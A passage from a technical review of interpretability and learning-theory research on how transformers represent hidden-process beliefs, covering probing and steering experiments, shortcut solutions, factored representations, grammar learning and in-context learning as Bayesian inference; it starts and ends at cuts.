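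Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which limits these weights. Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with several values of λ and kept the one that steered best. They also tried distributed alignment search, a method that finds directions by training directly on the effects of interventions. The errors in the table are mean squared errors:

| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering | Variance along its directions |
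|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

Ridge regression cut the steering error by a factor of about 100, almost matching the method trained on interventions. So the network has directions that carry the belief and control its output. But the triangle that ridge regression recovers is visibly distorted, with about 40 times the reading error. The near-perfect picture from ordinary regression depends largely on directions that don't affect the output. Testing the ordinary probe on held-out sequences did not reveal this problem, because it still read beliefs better than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues found the same contrast when they probed Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, for people's birth years.

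Abdullah X intervened differently, by sorting activations into four clusters, matching each cluster to a hidden state, and replacing the activation at one position with one from another sequence. In the easy version, a replacement from a different cluster changed the output about 27 times as much as one from the same cluster. The ratio was about 11 in the medium version and about 3 in the hard version, with very small changes in both cases. He also inserted the average activation of a chosen cluster, which moved the output towards the matching state's tokens in the easy and medium versions. In the hard version, the average of the wrong cluster worked almost as well. That result is stronger evidence against the network having four distinct internal states than against it representing beliefs, because an observer of the hard version would rarely be close to certain of any state.

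Both experiments changed activations at the end of the network, where the only remaining step is to produce next-token probabilities. This may explain part of the distortion that Emneby and colleagues found, since that step needs the logarithms of those probabilities, and taking logarithms bends the triangle. The experiments also don't show whether a network uses distinctions that matter only for later tokens, because the edits came so late and because, in Mess3, steering the belief is equivalent to steering the next-token odds. To test that, an experimenter would have to edit earlier layers of a network trained on a process such as Random-Random-XOR.

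Researchers have begun running similar tests on pretrained language models. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compares probe scores with intervention effects when Qwen3-1.7B processes HMM sequences. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one candidate belief geometry that both prediction and intervention support.

### Shortcuts that give the right states

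A network can also compute the correct hidden state without following the process step by step. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to output the state of an automaton at every position. An automaton is a machine whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input, so an observer who knows the starting state is never uncertain and only has to keep track of the state.

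A simple case is parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A recurrent network can track it by flipping a bit at every 1. A transformer can instead use attention to count all the 1s at once and an MLP to compute whether the count is odd.

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a shortcut exists for every finite-state automaton. Each token corresponds to a function from old states to new ones. A transformer can combine these functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that eight tokens need three rounds instead of eight steps. For a large class of automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence.

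Transformers learned such shortcuts through ordinary training and were accurate on sequences like those in the training data, but they often failed on sequences of unseen lengths. In the case of parity, an MLP that has learned which counts up to 50 are odd may still give the wrong answer for 51. When Liu, Ash and colleagues instead trained transformers to write out intermediate states, with a bias towards recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step solution.

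More recent work predicts which of these tasks transformers can extend to longer sequences. Earlier studies had linked success on longer strings to C-RASP, a simple programming language based on counting. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an exact test for whether a regular language can be written in C-RASP. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. Brackets nested to a fixed depth can be written in C-RASP, but parity and the flip-flop, a memory that stores the most recent of two symbols while ignoring other input, cannot.

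The number of hidden states does not reliably predict whether a network will succeed. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens from two very similar languages, one built from the blocks ab and bbaa and the other from ab and aabb. When tested on strings of up to 150 tokens, the transformers succeeded on one language and failed on the other. The researchers' theory predicted such differences better than earlier classifications did.

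Shortcuts therefore make a correct representation weaker evidence that a network performs inference step by step. A probe could find the correct state at every position of a training-length sequence even if the network has no update rule that it could keep applying to longer sequences. The sum of corrections in Mess3 is itself a kind of shortcut, since attention never computes one belief from the previous one.

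### Planets and board games

Another challenge comes from networks that predict almost perfectly but extrapolate badly when trained on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, in which the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies determine both the orbit and the gravitational force. A network that organizes its knowledge this way should learn to predict forces from a few examples. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small dataset) to predict forces, but its predictions were poor. They also searched for the formula that best described these predictions across many solar systems.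 Five different samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law when they applied it to a simple predictor that was given the true state.

Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello bear more directly on belief states. Two boards can allow the same next moves but lead to different games, so an optimal predictor has to distinguish them. After fine-tuning a model to reconstruct boards, they found that it often reconstructed a wrong board that had the right set of legal next moves. When they trained models on new tasks that depended on the board, the models also tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike.

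The original networks may still have contained the missing information. Shai and colleagues cite earlier studies that recovered the board state from the activations of Othello models. Their own work on Random-Random-XOR suggests one way both findings could be true. Distinctions that do not affect the next token can disappear before the last layer, so a model fine-tuned on few examples might rely mainly on what its last layer still separates.

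The planetary result has a different weakness as a test. Predicting an orbit requires the information in Newton's state, but a network could store this information as the shape and orientation of an ellipse, the planet's place on it and its timing. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that small changes in training determine which description a probe recovers.

They first examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had released. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. The law of gravity depends on distance, and a network can hardly calculate distances if it does not represent positions accurately.

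Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore trained transformers on continuous coordinates in a simpler setting, with one planet and a fixed sun. At first, small errors built up and sent the planet into the sun or out of the system. Adding noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks more robust. They then varied how many positions a network could see:

| Positions in view | Probe for forces, R² | Probe for the ellipse, R² |
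|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the network can estimate the velocity, but it also needs the acceleration to predict the next position. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path. The long-context networks also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The ellipse is a compact summary of everything in the past that matters for the future, which is all that optimal prediction requires.

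The reply only partly answers the original objection. It uses only linear probes, not interventions, and does not repeat the fine-tuning test. The force result may also be easier to obtain than it looks. Over a short time step, acceleration is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current position plus the previous one. A probe could therefore estimate the two components of the force from a linear combination of the network's inputs and its prediction. This does not account for the magnitude of the force, which a linear combination cannot give.

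### Which training conditions matter

The clearest condition for a network to represent a distinction is that the training loss depends on it. Tracking a long history helps reduce the loss in Mess3, whereas in Abdullah X's process the last few tokens contain nearly all the useful information. Context length matters for the same reason. In the orbit experiments, a shorter context made forces easier to recover but predictions worse, so improving prediction can make a particular law harder to recover.

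The format of the data also affects what a network can learn. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained networks on simple oscillations, varying the amount of data and the number of bins into which position was divided. The variance in position that a probe failed to explain, 1 − R², grew roughly as the number of bins to the power 1.33 and fell roughly as the number of training tokens to the power −1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore more than doubles the data a network needs to learn which bins are close together. Widening the network's vectors beyond a small size helped little.

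Architecture also imposes limits. Some versions of Mess3, for example, require a second attention head. The training objective is a third influence. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a transformer to predict its own next hidden vector as well as the next token. This pushes the network to store whatever it will need later in its current vector, as a recurrent network must, instead of looking back at earlier tokens for it.

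Most of the positive results come from small networks and processes with few dimensions. The full belief geometry of realistic data would not fit in one residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that a network might instead track parts of a process separately.

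## Processes made of parts: independent factors and nested grammars

A process can have parts in two senses. In parallel composition, several smaller processes run at once and each affects every token. The words of a football commentary, for example, depend on both the state of the match and the commentator's mood. In nested composition, units of the sequence sit inside larger units, as a noun phrase sits inside a clause and the clause inside a sentence. Both differ from a mixture of sources, in which only one source is active in any sequence, although Ray and colleagues note that each source in a mixture can have parallel parts.

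A predictor has to keep a fixed number of beliefs up to date when the parts are parallel, but when units are nested, it has to work out where each one begins and ends and keep track of every unfinished unit.

### Beliefs about parallel parts

A small process has two hidden states, a and b. From a, it always emits a 1, then stays or moves to b with equal probability. From b, it either emits a 0 and moves to a, or emits a 1 and stays, again with equal probability. Two independent copies of this process run together. An observer sees one letter per step (A if the copies emit 0 and 0, B for 0 and 1, C for 1 and 0, and D for 1 and 1), and the letters themselves don't indicate that there are two parts.

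The pair has four joint states: aa, ab, ba and bb. When the observer sees B, the first copy has emitted a 0 and the second a 1. Because the copies are independent, the probability of each joint move is the product of the probabilities of the two separate moves. The matrix that contains all these products is the tensor product of the two smaller matrices:

T(B) = T₁(0) ⊗ T₂(1)

Suppose the observer's belief also starts as a product, so that the probability of each joint state is the probability of the first copy's state times that of the second's. Updating the belief means multiplying by the matrix, which sums over the old states of both copies. Every term in the sum is something about the first copy times something about the second, so the sum splits in two:

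(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

The division that makes the probabilities add up to one splits in the same way, so the observer can update the two beliefs separately without losing information. If both copies start at (1/2, 1/2), then after the letter B the first is certainly in state a and the belief about the second is (1/3, 2/3). The joint probabilities are 1/3 for aa, 2/3 for ab and zero for ba and bb.

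A network could store these beliefs in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for each joint state, and because the probabilities sum to one, four states need three dimensions. A factored representation needs one dimension for each copy, or two in total. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. For five parts, each with a belief vector of three numbers, the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 5 × (3 − 1) = 10.

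The joint and factored representations hold the same information as long as the joint belief is the product of the beliefs about each part. In the joint representation, these beliefs lie on a curved surface that spans all 242 dimensions. A linear probe can recover the belief about each part from either representation, because the probability that a part is in a given state is a sum of joint probabilities. An experimenter therefore has to count dimensions to find out which representation a network uses.

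The parts don't have to be fully independent. Suppose the first copy's output determines which transition probabilities the second copy uses. Each token reveals both outputs, so the observer knows which probabilities applied and can still update the two beliefs separately. Such parts are conditionally independent given the token. The observer's initial joint belief must also be a product of separate beliefs about each part, but *Transformers learn factored representations* points out that slightly correlated beliefs move towards this form as tokens arrive.

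### Which representation transformers learn

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested this with five parts, three of them Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, every Mess3 process emits one of three sub-tokens and every Bloch Walk emits one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations has its own token, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The transformer receives only each token's number, which doesn't show whether the token shares a sub-token with another.

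The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on sequences of eight tokens. When the parts were independent, linear regression recovered the belief geometry of all five. The researchers then counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. The expected count was 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The measured count was about 100 before training and settled at 11.

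Networks with 480-dimensional residual streams also learned the factored representation, which suggests that the result is not simply due to a 120-dimensional stream being too small for the full joint representation. Networks trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens learned the factored representation too.

The hypothesis also predicts that different parts occupy subspaces at right angles. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found each part's subspace by varying that part's sub-tokens while holding the other four parts fixed. The dimensions for the five parts added up to 14, and all the activations together needed 12, so the subspaces shared few directions. This count does not establish right angles, since two lines at 45 degrees also span two dimensions. A separate measure of overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of parts, but only in the first two directions of each subspace,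 the two needed to represent each belief.

The trained network starts to separate the parts before its first layer. The vectors it assigns to its 433 tokens vary in only about 12 dimensions, the number needed to encode the sub-tokens separately (two for each three-way choice and three for each four-way choice). The final layer may also favour separate parts, because a transformer's output step adds up contributions before exponentiating, and when parts are independent, the logarithm of a token's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its sub-tokens' probabilities.

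In a second experiment, the parts formed a chain in which each part's sub-token selected the next part's transition probabilities. The hidden states were now correlated over the data as a whole, but the parts were still conditionally independent. The trained network again needed 10 dimensions.

The third experiment made the factored representation inaccurate. With probability ε, a random token replaced the true one. The small two-part process shows why this matters. Suppose ε is 0.2, the replacement is equally likely to be any of the four letters, and the first letter is A. The true pair emits A with probability 1/16, so a real A has probability 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05, and a random A has probability 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05. The two explanations are equally likely. If the A is real, both copies are in state a. If it is random, it reveals nothing about either. This links the two beliefs:

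| Joint state | Correct belief | Product of the two separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| ab | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| ba | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| bb | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Each copy is in state b with probability 1/4. But if the observer learned that the first copy was in b, it would know that the A had been random, and the probability that the second was in b would rise to 1/2, a dependence that separate beliefs about each copy cannot express.

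At every noise level from 0.1% to 50%, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later spread into more dimensions as the network learned the correlations. Up to 5% noise, the final result differed only slightly from the noiseless case. From 10% upwards, the networks used more dimensions as noise increased, but even at 50% the variance was distributed more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

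Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored representations, meaning that they tend to learn them even when another solution would predict better. A simpler explanation of the early collapse is that training tends to pick up first whatever reduces the loss most. The separate beliefs carry much of the useful information, so a network might learn them first without any preference for separate parts as such. The 95% threshold could also hide correlations that the network stores in low-variance directions. The steering experiments on Mess3 showed that a direction's variance is different from its effect on the output, and here the researchers measured the geometry without intervening on it.

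Recurrent networks gave a similar but less sharp result, so the tendency to factor is not specific to attention. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and in one with 64, about 16 did. LSTMs of the same size spread their activations over more dimensions.

The researchers also state a limit of their test. As in Mess3 on its own, each part's belief corresponds one to one with the probabilities of its next sub-token, so a network that represented only those probabilities, separately for each part, would show the same ten dimensions. The experiments are therefore evidence about how networks arrange predictive information, but they don't show whether networks keep more than they need to predict the next token.

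### Grammars and nested units

A network can reserve a subspace for each of five parallel parts because there are always five. It can't do this for nested units, because the number of unfinished units varies and they can all be of the same kind. For example, a sentence may contain a clause within a clause within a clause, all unfinished at once.

The standard model of nesting is the probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG). It has terminal symbols, which are the tokens, and nonterminal symbols, which stand for units such as phrases. Each rule replaces a nonterminal with a string of symbols, and the probabilities of the rules for each nonterminal add up to one. "Context-free" means that a rule applies in the same way whatever surrounds the nonterminal. The following grammar generates logical formulas from a start symbol S:

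| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → x | 0.6 |
| S → not S | 0.2 |
| S → ( S and S ) | 0.2 |

To generate the formula "( not x and x )", we apply the third rule, then the second rule to the first S, then the first rule to each remaining S. The probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0144. The record of which rule produced which part is called a parse tree.

To predict the next token, an observer has to remember whether each open bracket's "and" has appeared. After an inner bracket closes, the next token is "and" if the surrounding bracket has not had one yet, and a closing bracket if it has. As with matched parentheses, no finite HMM generates this process.

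The brackets make the structure visible, but in ordinary sentences an observer often has to infer it. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) gives the example "the complex houses", where "houses" can be a noun or a verb. When the structure is ambiguous like this, the observer's belief state is a probability distribution over the possible structures.

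The inside algorithm, a standard parsing method, calculates the probability that each nonterminal generates each stretch of a sentence. It begins with single tokens and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. If every rule produces two symbols, the calculation for nonterminal z is

inside(z, stretch) = sum over rules z → a b and over all ways to cut the stretch in two of [P(rule) × inside(a, left piece) × inside(b, right piece)]

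In work that first appeared in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of such a calculation in transformers trained on grammars. They could recover nonterminals from the final layer with linear probes, according to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026). They also found that the networks fetched partial results from other positions and combined them, according to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026). Both 2026 papers also construct transformers that can process such grammars, which proves that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them.

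What a network learns depends on whether it has to parse. If every sentence has a tree of the same shape, a token's position determines which unit it belongs to. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), a single pass from the tokens up to larger units is then enough, apart from a final layer, and trained transformers can find this solution. When the shape varies, a network also has to use the rest of the sentence to identify what unit each stretch of tokens forms, which is the "outside" half of the inside-outside algorithm. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that probes for nonterminals improved in stages during training, and that layers were organized very differently in networks trained on varying trees than in those trained on fixed trees.

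### Learning to parse from local statistics

Training data contain no parse trees, so a learner has to find the rules from the tokens. Parley and colleagues propose a way to infer them from statistics of neighbouring tokens. Their artificial grammars have L levels with v symbols at each. Every nonterminal has m₂ randomly chosen rules that produce pairs of symbols and m₃ that produce triples, so sentences are between 2^L and 3^L tokens long. The task is to name the symbol at the root of the tree from the sentence.

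If the pairs "ab" and "cd" can both come from the same nonterminal z, the root affects them only through z, so both pairs have the same pattern of correlation with the root. A learner can measure these correlations and group pairs with matching patterns without ever observing z. It then does the same for triples, after subtracting the correlations that come from pairs inside them. Finally, it replaces the tokens with the nonterminals they might represent and repeats the procedure one level up.

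Some of these replacements will be wrong. If one rule produces "abc" and another produces "ab", then "abc" might be one unit, or it might be "ab" followed by the start of another unit. Parley and colleagues proved that with exact correlations and a large vocabulary, these errors do not prevent the method from recovering the rules.

The amount of data needed depends on how many sentences it takes to distinguish the weakest relevant correlation from chance. When pairs and triples are equally common, the prediction is

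sentences needed ∝ 8^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

Each additional level therefore multiplies the requirement by 8m₂. Sentence length also grows exponentially with the number of levels, so the requirement grows only as a power of sentence length. The number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length, which rules out memorizing them.

Parley and colleagues tested the formula by training networks on grammars with different vocabulary sizes. In grammars with little ambiguity, m₂ is 1 and m₃ equals v, so doubling the vocabulary should require four times as much data. In grammars with three levels that use a quarter of all possible pairs and triples, doubling the vocabulary should require 32 times as much. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all along a sequence, matched both predictions. Transformers were tested only on the first prediction and matched it.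 A network with the possible unit lengths built in followed the same scaling but needed far less data than a transformer for three-level grammars.

The match is indirect evidence that networks find the rules through local correlations. The researchers did not show that gradient descent carries out their algorithm, and they call the link a conjecture. Their networks also received the correct root symbol for every training sentence, which a language model never does. In next-token prediction, the next token would have to take the place of the root. Parley and colleagues expect more data to reveal longer-range correlations, and with them larger units, as Cagnetta and Wyart found in 2024 for trees of fixed shape.

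Learning deep structure from tokens alone may require a lot of data. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, a 2026 analysis of fixed-tree grammars, finds that the amount of data needed for token-level training grows exponentially with the number of levels. When a network instead predicts its own internal representations, the amount needed does not depend on the number of levels, because each level provides targets for learning the next.

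### How the loss divides over a grammar

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) study next-token prediction on recursive grammars, where a unit can contain another of its own kind. They define a subgrammar as the part of a grammar that generates one kind of unit, such as all the rules for noun phrases. They prove that a model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible, is a sum over subgrammars.

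The reason is that the loss is a sum over tokens. In a grammar where every sentence is a subject followed by a predicate, each token belongs to one or the other, so the excess loss is the excess on subjects plus the excess on predicates given the subjects before them. The same division applies inside subjects and predicates, down to the smallest units.

Recursion multiplies errors. In the grammar for logical formulas, each use of a rule creates 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 new S symbols on average. A formula therefore contains 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 S symbols on average, and a model that makes the same average error on each has 2.5 times that error per formula. With a probability of 0.35 for the bracket rule and 0.45 for x, the factor would be 10. Unlike the general sum over subgrammars, this calculation assumes that the model treats a unit the same way wherever it occurs.

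The theorem is about the loss and holds for any next-token predictor, even one that represents no units, so evidence about networks has to come from training them. When Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers, the loss on all subgrammars fell in parallel. They prove that this happens if improving on one subgrammar never makes the model worse on another. They suspect their networks met this condition because the networks were large relative to the tiny grammars.

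Cagnetta and Wyart, by contrast, found distinct stages of learning. Schulz and colleagues point out that, unlike in their own set-up, Cagnetta and Wyart's grammars had no recursion and the networks predicted only the last token of each sentence. Nobody has yet combined the two results in one theory.

How a network represents data depends on the order of training as well as the structure of the data. Schulz and colleagues trained some networks on one subgrammar before the full grammar, and compared 30 runs with this first phase to 30 without it. In two-layer networks, the first phase raised the similarity between the attention layers of different runs from 0.249 to 0.303, on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained this way also separated sentences with the subgrammar more clearly from sentences without it.

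Low loss does not guarantee that a network has learned the recursive rule either. Schulz and colleagues trained a transformer on nested parentheses, then tested it on longer and longer inputs. The error stayed low when they lengthened the inputs by adding completed units at the same depth, but rose when they opened more and more brackets without closing them, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in every case.

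Deep nesting is rare in the training data, which may explain the failure. In the grammar for logical formulas, only about one formula in ten million begins with ten opening brackets, so mistakes on such formulas hardly affect the loss. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a transformer of the same size could handle much deeper nesting with the right weights, but that training does not find them.

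### Unseen combinations

Composition matters for generalization because a learner that has learned the parts of a process could handle combinations of them it has never seen. Suppose a process has five parts, and a learner can hold ten distinguishable beliefs about each. That makes 50 beliefs about individual parts and 100,000 combinations of those beliefs. A network that updates its belief about each part separately can apply what it has learned about one part regardless of what the other four are doing.

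Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, connect this ability to the geometry of a network's activations. They consider inputs with several yes-or-no properties, and linear classifiers trained on only some combinations of these properties to read each one from the activations. They proved that if the classifiers are right on every combination, and give the same probabilities whichever suitable subset they were trained on, then each activation vector must be a sum of one vector per property. Changing different properties must also move the activation vector in perpendicular directions. This geometry is also enough for the classifiers to succeed, and is essentially the factored representation that Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues found.

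Real image models only partly have this structure. In the models that Uselis and colleagues examined, sums of this kind explained about 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models that fitted the pattern better also classified unseen combinations more accurately. But the theorem takes the network's activations as given, so it does not explain why training would place an unseen combination correctly. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) also shows that models learning a new task can fail to generalize to new combinations even when their input represents each part separately.

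The experiment with five parallel parts did not test unseen combinations, because its training and test sequences came from the same process. Its design also makes such a test difficult, because every combination of sub-tokens has its own token, and the network would have learned no vector for a new one. An experimenter would instead have to withhold certain combinations of histories, for example by never letting two parts be in particular states at the same time during training. Parley and colleagues' networks did have to classify new sentences, but these came from the same grammar and had the same number of levels. The parentheses experiment went beyond the usual training data, and the network's accuracy declined.

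None of these experiments measured few-shot learning. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) proposes that when a prompt calls for a new combination of operations found in the training text, a model that has learned the operations separately can recombine them. Its mathematical bound requires training data with enough compositional structure, a condition that experimenters can test by varying the hierarchy in artificial data. There is also evidence for the reverse effect. In *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), transformers trained specifically to learn from context handled new combinations better than those without that training.

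## Data from many sources: why good prediction requires learning from context

In the experiments so far, a single process, sometimes with several parts, generated all the training data. Language models train on text from many sources, such as forums, encyclopedias and program code, and each document usually comes from only one. Ray and colleagues give the example of "Do not make", which could begin a forum post or an instruction manual. A reader who works out which one it is can better predict the rest.

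### Two coins in one hidden Markov model

To write such a mixture of sources as a single HMM, we pool the hidden states of all the sources and set the probability of moving between sources to zero. With two sources, the matrix for token x is

| | to states of source 1 | to states of source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| from states of source 1 | T₁(x) | 0 |
| from states of source 2 | 0 | T₂(x) |

Such a matrix is block-diagonal, meaning that every entry outside the diagonal blocks is zero. The generator therefore never leaves the block it starts in, but an observer who can't see which block that is has to infer it.

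The simplest example has two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.8 and one that lands heads with probability 0.2. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. Each coin's flips are independent, so each source has a single hidden state and each block is a single number. The matrix for heads has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal, and the matrix for tails has 0.2 and 0.8.

The observer starts with the belief (1/2, 1/2). After three heads and one tail, multiplying by the four matrices gives 1/2 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.0512 for the first coin and 1/2 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0032 for the second. The odds are 16 to 1, so the first coin has a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. The probability that the next flip is heads is therefore

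16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76

The last column of the table gives the expected loss on the next flip if the coin is in fact the first one:

| Flips so far | Odds for the first coin | Probability of heads next | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| H | 4 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.774 |
| HH | 16 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.727 |
| HHH | 64 to 1 | 0.79 | 0.722 |
| HHHT | 16 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.727 |

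An observer who knew from the start which coin was being flipped would have an expected loss of 0.722 bits, so a few flips bring an observer who didn't know close to that loss. The second observer's knowledge of the two coins and rule for updating the belief stayed the same throughout. In a trained network, the weights would hold this knowledge and rule, and the flips would change only the activations. The predictions would improve while the weights stayed fixed, which is in-context learning in the sense of falling error.

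The prediction improves only on average. One time in five, the first coin starts with a tail, and the expected loss on the second flip then rises to 1.43 bits. Averaged over both possible first flips, the expected loss is 0.90 bits.

### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to propose that few-shot learning in language models is inference of this kind. In one of its examples, a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Xie and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from biographies that a nationality tends to follow a name, and that it infers from the prompt that this pattern applies.

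In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, which sets the transition probabilities of an HMM. The concept stays the same throughout the document, so the training data are a mixture of sources. A model that has learned this distribution exactly predicts an answer by averaging over concepts:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

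If the examples in the prompt concentrate the second factor on the right concept, the model answers as if it knew the task.

Prompts don't look like training documents. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, but the prompt jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and by chance they might be less improbable under a wrong concept than under the right one. The standard theorems about Bayesian inference don't cover this case, because they typically assume that the observations are independent or come from the distribution the model has learned.

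Xie and colleagues proved that inference succeeds anyway if each example contains enough evidence. For every rival concept, the average evidence per example for the right concept, summed over the example's tokens, must exceed a bound on how much the example's unnatural start and the separator before it could favour the rival. For instance, if an example provides 1.5 nats of evidence and the bound is 0.5, the right concept gains at least 1 nat per example on average, and the odds of the rival shrink by a factor of about 2.7 each time. With enough examples, the model's top answer is then the best possible one. If the evidence is smaller than the bound, the theorem doesn't guarantee this, but the rival concept then makes similar predictions. Under some further assumptions, they show that the remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

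The proof also assumes that the prompt's concept occurred in the training data and that the separator is not much more likely under one concept than another. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* points to the less obvious assumption that similar texts about different entities, such as biographies of different people, tend to appear next to each other in the training data.

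If the theory is right, longer examples should help even when the extra text has nothing to do with the answer, because every token is evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a task in which the model completes a passage. Accuracy was 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five long ones. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer did not help (69.6%), while using ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The differences are in the predicted direction but small.

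For a more controlled test, Xie and colleagues created a synthetic dataset called GINC. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a table gives the token for each pair. The entity changes rarely, like the subject of a biography, while the property changes often. The concept determines which properties tend to follow which. They trained networks on 1,000 documents from five concepts, about ten million tokens, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

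When all training documents came from one concept, additional examples in the prompt no longer helped. Training on random transitions also failed, although the data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning therefore requires documents that differ from each other in a consistent way, not just a variety of token pairs.

### Why the loss has to fall

Xie and colleagues assumed a particular kind of data and prompt. Riechers and colleagues set prompts aside and asked what follows from low training loss alone, for any data and any architecture. Their argument starts from the division of the expected loss into a sum over positions, where each term is at least the entropy of the token given the tokens before it. It continues in three steps:

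1. A model reaches the lowest possible total only if it reaches this floor at every position.
2. If the data are stationary, the floor never rises from one position to the next.
3. The in-context loss of such a model therefore never rises either, and it falls wherever additional context makes the next token more predictable.

By Step 1, a model can't make up for a poor prediction at one position by going below the floor at another. This also makes the argument robust to small errors. If the total loss on a sequence is within 0.1 bits of the minimum, the loss at every position is within 0.1 bits of its floor, because the amounts above the floor are never negative and add up to at most 0.1 bits. With the two coins, a model that ignored the earlier flips would have a total loss about 27 bits higher over 100 flips than one that used them, so training strongly favours using them.

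Step 2 depends on stationarity, which means that a stretch of tokens has the same statistics wherever in the sequence it begins. Writing H for entropy, we can compare the floors at the third and second positions:

H(X₃ | X₁, X₂) ≤ H(X₃ | X₂) = H(X₂ | X₁)

The inequality holds because additional information never increases entropy on average. The equality holds because, in stationary data, the third token depends on the second exactly as the second depends on the first. The same argument applies at every later position. For the two coins, the floor is 1 bit at the first flip, 0.90 at the second and 0.86 at the third, and it approaches 0.72 with more flips.

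Real documents are only roughly stationary. A file of program code may open with a standard licence notice, which is much easier to predict than the code that follows. Both the floor and the loss of a perfect predictor then rise when the notice ends. Riechers and colleagues therefore apply the result to data that are approximately stationary.

The theory also gives the total increase in prediction loss from not knowing the source. The excess at a position is its floor minus the value that the floor approaches in the long run. Riechers and colleagues show that the excesses over the first L positions add up to the information that these L tokens share with the rest of the sequence. With two coins, past flips help predict future flips only by revealing which coin is being flipped, so the excesses add up to at most 1 bit, however long the sequence.

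*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* connects the same sum of losses over positions to data compression. In prequential coding, a sender encodes each item using the predictions of a model fitted to the items before it, and the code's total length is the sum of the prediction losses. A learner that needs fewer items to make good predictions produces a shorter code. Training a network to lower its loss at every position therefore rewards fast learning from context.

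Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers on a range of simple processes and found that their in-context losses converged to the calculated floors as training progressed. In the Even process, where the number of 1s between any two 0s is even, the excess shrinks exponentially with context, because a single 0 resolves the observer's uncertainty. In mixtures, an observer may have to accumulate evidence over a much longer context.

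### Many coins and a power law

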